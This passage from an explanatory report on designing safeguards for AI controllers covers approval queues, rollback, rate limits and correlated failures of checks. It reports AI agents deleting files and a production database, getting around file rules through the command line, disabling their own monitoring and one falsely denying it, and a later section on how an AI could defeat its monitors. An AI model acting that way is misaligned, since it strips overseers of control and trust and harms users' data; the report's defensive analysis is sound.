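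In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not has not reached an acceptable minimal-risk condition. Smith also notes that some cars were blocking others. Staff who answer requests strictly in the order they arrive could therefore spend time on cars that can't move until somebody frees the car in front.

### How a queue of requests grows

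This can happen quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to occupy 8.3 people. Nine people could handle the average load, but requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and the time to answer each one varies widely, a car waits about 34 seconds on average for one of the nine people to become free. With 12 people, the average wait is between one and two seconds.

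If a blackout made every car send ten requests an hour, answering all 10,000 would occupy 83 people. A staff of 20 could answer only 2,400, so it would fall another 7,600 behind each hour.

The real backlog would stop growing sooner, because a car waiting for an answer cannot reach another dark signal and ask again. The queue levels off when the moving cars send requests as fast as the staff can answer them. At ten requests an hour each, 240 moving cars would send the 2,400 an hour that the staff can handle. The other 760 would be stopped, each for about 19 minutes at a time, and the fleet would be close to this state within 20 minutes of the surge. Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 520 cars stopped, but the original 20 people could keep up if each car sent only two requests an hour.

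Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to Waymo (2026). If every car were driving and each answer took 30 seconds, the staff could handle 2.8 requests per car per hour. Nobody outside the company can compare that with the real rate, because all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned, including Waymo, refused to say how often their staff intervene.

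### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight of some of these systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, detect problems, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

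The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, the electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure. Article 14 was due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment has postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a start date of 2 August 2028.

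The article requires human approval of each action only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where two people must give it. Operators of other systems could therefore comply with supervision and a reliable way to stop the AI. On a power grid, the safe state after a stop would have to be something like a return to conventional control.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law pays too little attention to design and context as causes of this bias. The approval experiments support that criticism. When Hossain and colleagues changed only what people saw on the screen, dangerous approvals fell by more than half. Nobody has shown a comparable improvement in these tasks from warning reviewers about automation bias.

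### Choosing when to ask and what happens without an answer

The simplest way to help reviewers is to ask them less often. In Yan's study, people who answered ten selected prompts blocked nearly as much overreach as those who answered all 18. The model had sent them every overreaching action, but a real classifier will let some through without asking anyone. After the blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a region as having no power, so that cars there can account for dark signals and request fewer confirmations.

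Better prompts take longer to answer. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the plainest screen and 33 seconds with the best. At the slower rate, a developer who answers 100 prompts in an afternoon would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27, and would probably start skimming. The invented fleet would need twice as many staff. A designer who wants people to consider consequences therefore also has to cut the number of requests.

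Approving a plan can replace many small approvals with one that people seem to take more seriously. A plan approval protects the user only if the agent keeps to the plan. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. Software can enforce the approved plan by turning it into permissions, much as Progent does with its rules for each task, and asking the person again only when the agent needs something outside them.

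Staffing has to allow for events that make many systems send requests at once, which can't be predicted from an average of quiet days. Since the blackout, Waymo has set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals so that it can respond sooner. A company could also stop sending cars into the area when the queue of requests reaches a set length. If the hypothetical fleet kept 760 of its cars at the depot, 20 people could handle the requests from the remaining 240.

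Finally, the designer must decide what the system does if no answer comes. For a software agent, not acting is usually safe, apart from the delay. A car waiting in an intersection is already causing a problem, so it needs a time limit after which it clears the junction and pulls over, or treats the signal as a four-way stop if it can do so safely. The 7,000 crossings suggest that Waymo's cars could often treat the signal this way, although a person may have confirmed some of those crossings. On a grid, keeping the present settings is a reasonable default until a line starts to overload, and then a conventional controller has to act without waiting for the dispatcher. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. If nobody responds, the action goes ahead, so the user depends on being able to undo it.

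## Limiting and undoing damage

Some bad actions will get past every filter, monitor and reviewer. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, missed 17% of the overreaching actions in Anthropic's test. Engineers therefore also limit how far a mistake can spread and prepare ways to reverse it.

When harm builds up steadily, its size is roughly

harm = share exposed × time × harm per minute at full exposure,

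where the time runs from the mistake until someone has detected and reversed it. Suppose an AI controller sends a faulty setting to 10,000 servers that handle a million requests a minute, and the setting makes one request in 100 fail. If detection takes 10 minutes and reversal takes 5, then 150,000 requests fail. If the setting goes to only 1% of the servers at first, 1,500 fail. Engineers call this a staged release.

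A small first stage can also slow detection. Suppose the setting makes one request in 10,000 fail, and the monitor needs 20 failures to raise an alarm. That takes 12 seconds with every server exposed and 20 minutes with 1% exposed. Twenty requests fail before the alarm in both cases, so staging helps only during the five minutes of reversal, when 5 more requests fail instead of 500. If the first stage lasts only 10 minutes, the setting reaches all the servers before the alarm, and most of that benefit disappears.

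The first servers also have to resemble the rest. If a fault affects only one type of processor, a first stage without that processor will not reveal it. Staging is harder on a power grid because all the generators on the network share one frequency, so a large disturbance in one place affects all of them.

### Limits on size, speed and repeated errors

A grid operator can limit how fast an AI controller changes a battery's output. If the controller can change it by at most 2 MW a minute, and somebody stops the controller within three minutes, the output will be off by at most 6 MW. A cap on the total change limits the error even if nobody notices it. But the battery may need to reach full output within a second when a power station fails, so the designer has to leave that response to a conventional controller that isn't subject to the limit.

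Rate limits matter more for software agents, which can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted that many files in that time, or about 466 a second. A limit of 100 deletions a minute would have allowed about 170. The limit has to count files rather than commands, because a single command can delete a folder containing all 48,000.

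Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend nesting limits on an agent. A sandbox confines the agent, further restrictions limit its access to files and the network, and caps on requests and spending limit what the agent can still do. Each layer reduces both the damage and the useful work the agent can do.

An automatic cut-off stops the AI controller after a set number of errors. Claude Code, for example, stops after three blocked actions in a row. This limits the harm to that number multiplied by the most harm one error can do. The cut-off works well if an error means nothing happened, but an agent can also receive an error after its command has taken effect. If a payment service charges a customer and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, an agent that tries again will charge the customer twice.

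In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this fault in 12 business tasks, using two small open models. Agents that simply retried, up to three times, caused duplicate effects in 53% of 960 trials, including every trial of the five tasks where the server could not recognise a repeated command. The usual remedy is to attach a unique label to each intended action so the server can ignore repeats. This cut duplicates from 60% to zero for subscription renewals and from 35% to zero for wire transfers. Across all 12 tasks, the rate fell only to 45%, because many of the simulated servers ignored the labels. Where a server does not support labels, the agent should check whether the first attempt worked before trying again.

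### Two outages caused by conventional automation

Two large outages show how these safeguards can fail. Neither involved an AI controller, so they are evidence about automation in general.

On 4 October 2021, a Meta engineer ran a command to measure the spare capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, and the command disconnected all of them. Meta's tool for checking such commands should have stopped it, but the tool had a bug. An automatic cut-off then made the outage worse, because the servers that supply Facebook's internet addresses withdraw themselves when they cannot reach a data centre. That is sensible if one site has a fault, but every site withdrew at once, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

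The command affected the whole network at once, so how quickly engineers detected the fault hardly mattered. Reversing it was slow because their remote access and many of their internal tools depended on the failed network, and they had to send people to the data centres. Engineers therefore need a way to carry out a rollback that doesn't depend on the system they are restoring. Meta also had to restore its services gradually, because a sudden return of all the traffic could have caused new failures.

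The Amazon Web Services outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began with a program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. Several copies of the program run at once for reliability. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, because it relied on an outdated check that its set was still current. Another copy then deleted the old set as obsolete, which left the service in northern Virginia with no addresses. The program could not repair this, and engineers took more than two and a half hours to restore the addresses by hand.

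Problems in other services lasted into the next afternoon. Some load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, received unreliable health reports and removed working capacity from service. Engineers had to turn off this automatic removal. Amazon later said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove, in effect a rate limit on an automatic cut-off.

### How often to save, and what a saved copy misses

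A checkpoint is a saved copy of a computation's state. If a machine fails, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since. Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely loses more work at each failure. If a save takes time δ, failures come every M on average, and the job works for a time τ between saves, the share of time lost is about

δ/τ + τ/(2M).

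The second term is there because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

τ = √(2δM).

With 5 minutes to save and a failure every 24 hours (1,440 minutes), the best interval τ is √(2 × 5 × 1,440), or 120 minutes. The machine loses about 8.3% of its time if it saves every two hours. It would lose 17.7% if it saved every 30 minutes or every eight hours. If the job moves to a cluster twice as large and failures come every 12 hours, the best interval drops to 85 minutes.

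The formula assumes that the failure is obvious, as when a machine stops. If a fault or an AI controller corrupts the data and the job keeps running, the next checkpoint saves the corruption too. Suppose an operator saves every two hours and keeps the last three copies. The oldest is never more than six hours old, so corruption that goes unnoticed for seven hours is in all three. Saving more often leaves less time to notice corruption unless the operator also keeps more copies.

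The operator therefore has to keep some saved copies for longer than a problem might plausibly go unnoticed, for example one a day for a month. Checking the data before each save also helps, as the checksum method from 1984 does for some calculations. Restoring the last clean copy still discards all the good work done since.

### STRATUS and the value of undoing a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that repair cloud services. The system gives each state of the service a severity score, which is a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. One agent records the current state and tries a repair of up to 20 commands. If the score is higher afterwards, another agent undoes the commands in reverse order. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software update raises the score from 15 to 24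 and then to 30, so the agent undoes it and the score returns to 15. A good update raises the score from 15 to 22 but then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps it.

Chen and colleagues prove that the score is never higher after a repair than before it. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make the second assumption more realistic, STRATUS rejects or replaces commands that it cannot reverse, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The guarantee doesn't apply during a repair, so customers would still experience the state with a score of 30 until the undo finished. Damage that sets off no alert, breaks no service guarantee and leaves every machine healthy would not raise the score.

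The group measured the undo step separately on 13 repair problems in emulated cloud systems, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo each failed repair, then retry | 9 of 13 | 812 s |
| Retry without undoing | 3 of 13 | 1,222 s |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 s |

Retrying alone solved one more problem, while undoing the failed repair before retrying solved another six. Chen and colleagues attribute this to failed repairs leaving the system in a worse state, which makes the next repair harder. Thirteen problems is a small sample, and a stronger model might succeed more often on the first attempt and need the undo less. Still, this is unusually direct evidence for rollback, because most designs include it without testing what it adds.

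On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight problems it succeeded because the artificial fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected program. A real configuration error would remain after a restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, finds that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

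### Grid-Agent's rollback happens in a simulation

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also reverses changes, but only on a simulated copy of the grid. A language model proposes a repair for overloaded lines, bad voltages or disconnected areas, and can switch lines, use batteries or cut some customers' demand. A conventional solver applies the plan to the copy, and a validator checks that the problem is gone and no new one has appeared. If the plan did not help, the copy returns to its earlier state and the model tries again.

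Zhang and colleagues tested six models on standard grids of up to 69 buses, with as many as 29 simultaneous violations. Four models solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63% and 44%. The fastest successful model took less than six seconds on average. They did not test the system without rollback, and the paper's pseudocode contains no step that reverses a failed plan, so rollback's contribution is unknown. They also left a comparison with conventional optimisation software to future work. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* rates Grid-Agent's verification as partial.

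This rollback happens in a simulated copy of the grid, so it protects the real grid in the same way as a check before a command takes effect. It makes sense to catch mistakes at that stage because returning a switch to its old position would not undo a blackout. But the rollback does not protect the grid if the copy is wrong and a plan that worked in the simulation overloads a real line.

### Files that agents damaged

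*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated effect. Among the cases of harm or attack where the outcome was known, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved some permanent loss. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

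These percentages do not show how often agents damage files. They probably overrepresent permanent losses, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute. The reports are better evidence about causes. In 77 of them, an agent used the command line to get around a rule that covered only its built-in tools.

YoloFS is a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area. The agent sees its edits as if they had been applied, but the user's files don't change until the user accepts the edits, which the agent can't do itself. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state. Git, which programmers normally use to undo changes, covers only the files it tracks, and an agent can delete its history. YoloFS also covers files outside the project. It cannot make an agent forget a password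 the agent has read, so it asks the user before letting the agent read sensitive files.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of them. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal. In one, an installation script overwrote the user's settings, and the agent judged the change "safe and expected". The original files were still intact, but a user would have had to spot the problem in the final review.

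The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so the damage was easy to see in a list of changed files. After a long session, the list could run to hundreds of files, and the reviewer would face the same difficulties as someone answering many approval prompts. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced interruptions from an average of 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with almost the same success rate.

### A production database deleted in one call

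In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, one call to the cloud provider, Railway, erased the database and all the backups stored with it. The outage lasted 30 hours. YoloFS could not have prevented this deletion, because the data was on Railway's servers.

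Railway already had a safeguard against this. Customers who deleted storage through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the storage immediately and permanently. Another customer had lost a database through such a request on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained that the 48 hours applied only to the website. It is unknown whether an AI was involved in that case.

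Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway eventually recovered PocketOS's data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. According to a reply in another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the data came from a snapshot that Railway keeps in case a customer wants to undo such a deletion. The reply adds that deleting tables inside a database is different from deleting the storage that holds it. An agent with the database password could therefore still cause a loss that the delay does not cover. The customer needs backups under a separate account that the agent cannot use.

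Backups can also be incomplete. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that backups restored only part of the data.

### Where approval is needed

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or whoever it acts for must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. PocketOS's deletion failed the second condition, since only Railway could restore the data. A sent message fails the third, because its readers still know what it said even if the sender deletes it. A correction or a refund compensates for an action without undoing it.

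Even an exact undo can do harm if other people have kept working. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved file erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the versions kept both people's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. In another experiment, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had since added.

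| Action | Best remedy afterwards | What remains | Suitable control beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a private file | Restore the saved copy | Nothing, if nobody has edited it since | Let it run and review it later |
| Network configuration | Load the last working version | Traffic lost in the meantime | Staged release with automatic rollback |
| Payment | Refund | Delay and possibly fees | Spending cap, with approval above it |
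| Message to a customer | Correction | The customer has read it | Approval, or a delay before sending |
| Disconnecting a power line | Reconnect it | Any blackout it caused | Simulation, then approval if time allows |
| Steering a moving car | Steer back or brake | Any collision | Safety filter, because approval is too slow |

Approval is most useful for actions that nobody can undo and that can wait for an answer. An action that takes effect in milliseconds needs an automatic limit instead, however serious it is. Some reversible actions may also need approval, because they can do lasting harm before anyone reverses them. If a configuration change cuts off a hospital's network for ten minutes, an operator can reverse the change but can't undo any harm the outage caused. Huang and Zhou therefore consider both potential damage and reversibility when choosing which actions need approval.

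Sorting actions this way does not necessarily reduce the number of approval prompts. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent sessions, the rules would have triggered 1,904 prompts, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Their rules flagged the harmful action in all 29 traceable attacks, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but they caught the extra 11 only because they treat visiting a web page as a possible leak. The classification is also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only half matched the originals, and most of the changed ratings became more cautious.

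A designer can reduce the number of approval requests by making more actions reversible. A mail server can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a storage provider can keep deleted data for 48 hours. The agent can then continue without asking, and a person can review several actions together before they become final. But the delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. If an agent deletes an archive on Friday evening and nobody looks for it until Monday, a 48-hour delay will have expired.

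## Combining safeguards that do not fail together

A designer who adds a second safeguard usually expects it to catch most of what the first one misses. Two safeguards are independent if a miss by one does not change the chance of a miss by the other. If two independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, only 1% of those actions get past both.

That figure is too low if the safeguards are prone to common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several safeguards together. Suppose a fifth of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause, such as a faulty sensor that both rely on. That cause defeats both safeguards on 2% of dangerous actions. Each safeguard misses another 8% from independent causes, so both miss the same action this way 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64%, of the time. In total, about 2.6% of dangerous actions get past both safeguards. Reliability engineers call the shared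 fraction, here 0.2, the beta factor.

| Safeguards, each missing 10% | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if a fifth are shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

A third or fourth safeguard with the same weakness adds false alarms and cost but hardly any protection. Giving one of the first two its own sensor would be better. If that halved the shared fraction, two safeguards would miss 1.8%, which is less than four safeguards would miss with the original overlap.

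The study of 1,053 testers in Claude Code provides real counts for the same calculation, because the classifier and the testers judged the same planted commands. The classifier missed 116 commands and the testers missed 910, or 86.4%. If these misses were independent, about 100 commands would have got past both. But Anthropic reports that the testers blocked only 6 of the commands the classifier allowed, so 110 got past both. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. A few subtle commands, repeated across many sessions, could account for much of that difference.

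Even so, the overlap matters less here than the testers' low catch rate. Adding a person cut the classifier's 116 misses by 5%, and the cut would have been only 14% if the two had failed independently. An operator considering another reviewer should therefore test it on the actions that the existing safeguards missed, because its score on dangerous actions in general could be misleading.

### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

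Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software reliable, some had several programmers write the same program separately, ran all the versions and took the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In 1984, the researchers ran every version on the same million random inputs.

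Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. For example, two programs from different universities failed 2,297 and 936 times. They had 325 failures in common, compared with about two expected by chance.

The students made some of the same errors. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong answer once a computer rounds the numbers. Several overlooked one of the ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove unusual errors and leave the common ones. They caution that other programs may behave differently. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but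 the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

Language models also share errors, even models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more errors in common. Upgrading every model on a panel could therefore reduce mistakes but make the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

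Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. However many models join, the total cannot exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

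Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagree and counted a model as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But two other studies also found highly correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, estimates that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so switching families helped more than changing the prompt. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlated at 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

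These studies give conflicting evidence on whether a panel is worth having. Kohli's best single model matched or beat the panel on every dataset, while the *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. An operator would have to compare a panel with the best single model on the task in question.

The most relevant evidence for software agents is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested combinations of checks on 560 dangerous agent actions. Two language models from the same company each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. A set of 174 written rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those models, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Pairing models from different companies gave no clear advantage over pairing models from the same company.

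The rules match patterns in the text of a command, while the models judge its meaning, so they would plausibly fail on different actions. Yang did not establish that they are fully independent or test them against an attacker trying to defeat both. The rules also have to suit the task. They missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions that they did not target. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the rule set's overall misses by a fifth but did not improve any combination with three models, because those models already caught the extra cases.

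These results favour the combination in Claude Code, where fixed rules run before a classifier, over a panel made only of models. They also make the 0.3% miss rate in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* harder to generalise, because its panel contained only language models.

### When sharing the work weakens the checking

Even the corrected calculation assumes that each component checks as carefully in a group as it would alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this can be false. They asked either one agent or a team to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both goals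 at once, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. With two other models the gap was about 35 points, and with two less capable ones it was about 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A test of one agent, or one team on one task, would therefore be a poor guide to how another team will behave.

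In the logs, members of the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem after discovering it. These differences may explain why the sepsis teams did worse, since they statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained the gap on the news task less clearly.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one agent responsible for them, with authority to change any part. The results come only from Claude models and from tasks with impossible goals. Still, they are a reason not to assume that more reviewers means more checking. With independent errors, two reviewers who each miss 10% of problems would together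 miss 1%, but they would miss 2% if having a second reviewer made the first careless enough to miss 20%.

### Safeguards that work against each other

A blackout on 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, whose grids failed within a minute and a half, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary of the official investigation from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of oscillations, poor voltage control and generators that disconnected. No AI was at fault, but some safeguards made the collapse worse.

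ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the sequence. Operators first had to calm oscillations on the grid. Their measures worked but left power lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Protective equipment then began to disconnect generators because the voltage was too high. Many of these generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage further and led to more disconnections. Three groups of generators, totaling about 2,000 megawatts, disconnected within 20 seconds.

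The grid's frequency dropped as generation fell, which triggered load shedding. Load shedding could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage, and it tends to raise the voltage further because disconnecting customers reduces the load on lines.

Disconnecting may have been the right response for an individual generator, since high voltage can damage equipment, but the small margin between normal operating voltage and the disconnection threshold made it dangerous for the grid. Spain allowed its main network to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, and generators could disconnect at 435 or 440, according to Meyer-Tien in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. Some protection settings also differed from the requirements. The trade publication Enlit reports that protection with no time delay can disconnect generators unnecessarily during a brief rise in voltage. A short delay might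 keep them connected, but it would expose the equipment to high voltage for longer. Engineers cannot choose that delay by testing one generator, because the effect on the grid depends on how many others respond at the same time.

A designer can also create a gap by switching off one safeguard to keep it from interfering with another. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but the NTSB found that the braking system was designed to switch off whenever Uber's automated driving system was under test. If both systems had been active, they could have sent conflicting commands to the brakes.

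Uber's system did not fill the gap. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her, for example from a vehicle to an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then, it did not brake hard. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. If maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system would sound a warning and slow the car gradually, leaving any further action to the human operator. Uber said that leaving out emergency braking reduced the potential for erratic behaviour, according to the summary in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary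 Report Highway HWY18MH010*. The operator had been streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour shortly before that. If it had braked at 7 m/s², the system's own limit, as soon as it recognised the danger, it would have hit her at roughly 20 miles an hour, assuming the brakes responded instantly. The impact might still have killed her, but pedestrians are more likely to survive at lower speeds.

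Volvo's braking was off because Uber's system was driving, and Uber's system held back its own braking because a person was supposed to intervene. Uber had also removed a second operator from its test cars, leaving one person to watch both the system and the road. Each decision relied on a safeguard that another decision had weakened. A designer can let two systems control the same brakes by setting a priority in advance, such as always obeying the stronger request. That rule would need checking, since unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision.

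### Why the AI must not control its own safeguards

An AI controller can also create a common-cause failure by weakening the safeguard meant to catch its next mistake. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The same month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping.

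An agent that disables a monitor to speed up a task leaves the system as exposed as one that disables it to hide something. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful actions while it is on, but the agent has switched it off before one harmful action in ten. The monitor then misses 10% plus 5% of the remaining 90%, or 14.5% in total, although tests with the monitor always on would still show a 5% miss rate.

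The Simplex guarantee holds for any command the AI issues, but both it and safety filters depend on the AI having no other way to affect the system. The table shows which part of each guarantee fails when the AI does have another way.

| What the AI can change | What the designer can no longer guarantee |
|---|---|
| The monitor's alarm or threshold | In Simplex, the switch happens while recovery is still possible |
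| The switch or the computer that runs it | In Simplex, the fallback takes control when needed |
| The fallback's program or stored plan | In Simplex, the fallback keeps the system within its limits |
| The filter's limits or model | Every command that the filter allows keeps the system in its safe set |
| The sensor readings or map that the checks use | The checks start from the system's true state |
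| Another route to the equipment | Every command passes through the check |

*Synergistic Simplex* states some of these assumptions in its proof. Its check must never approve an unsafe action, and the safety layer must always have a safe action available. The proof also depends on a map of how faults can pass from one component to another. If the AI could rewrite the safety layer's files, faults could spread by a route missing from the map, and the proof would no longer apply.

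The protection therefore has to come from outside the AI. The vehicle design by Nesti and colleagues runs the monitor and fallback in an isolated part of the chip, and the seL4 design has the operating system's kernel block forbidden calls. For a cloud agent, an operator can keep the filter's limits under an account the agent cannot use and send logs to a machine it cannot reach. The equipment should accept commands only from the filter, so that the agent cannot bypass it by finding another route to the equipment. If the monitor stops sending a regular signal, the system should switch to its fallback, because silence could mean something has disabled the monitor.

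This separation is difficult if the agent's job is to maintain the same computers that run its monitoring. The agent may have good reasons to restart a program or change a permission. The operator can let it do so for ordinary services while requiring a person's approval for any change to a safeguard. But the agent may also affect a safeguard indirectly, for example by filling the disk where a monitor writes its logs, so the protected components have to include everything the safeguards depend on.

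### Layers in Google's data-centre cooling

Google's cooling system is a useful example of a complete layered design because its process is slow and its fallback is safe. According to DeepMind's 2018 description, the AI received a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and the system looked for settings that would save energy within the operators' limits. It also estimated its confidence in each action and discarded the low-confidence ones.

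The remaining actions had to pass two checks. The AI system compared them with a list of limits set by the operators, and then the data centre's local control system applied its own limits. If the AI broke a rule or lost its connection, the local system could gradually take over, using conventional cooling rules.

These layers differ in how much they depend on the AI. The AI produces the confidence estimate, so an error in what it has learned could affect both the action and the estimate. The local check is more independent because it runs in separate software at the site and does not rely on the AI's predictions. The conventional rules do not need the AI at all.

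DeepMind reported that energy savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% about nine months later. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials of a related system at two commercial sites. These results show that an AI controller can save energy while operating within these layers, but they don't measure how many dangerous settings each layer would catch.

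Several layers could still fail together if they rely on the same sensor. If a temperature sensor reads three degrees too low, the AI may reduce the cooling too far, and both checks may approve the change because the reported temperature is within limits. The conventional rules would fail similarly if they used the same reading. A separate thermometer connected directly to an alarm would catch the error without adding another check on the AI.

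## Measuring whether a safeguard works

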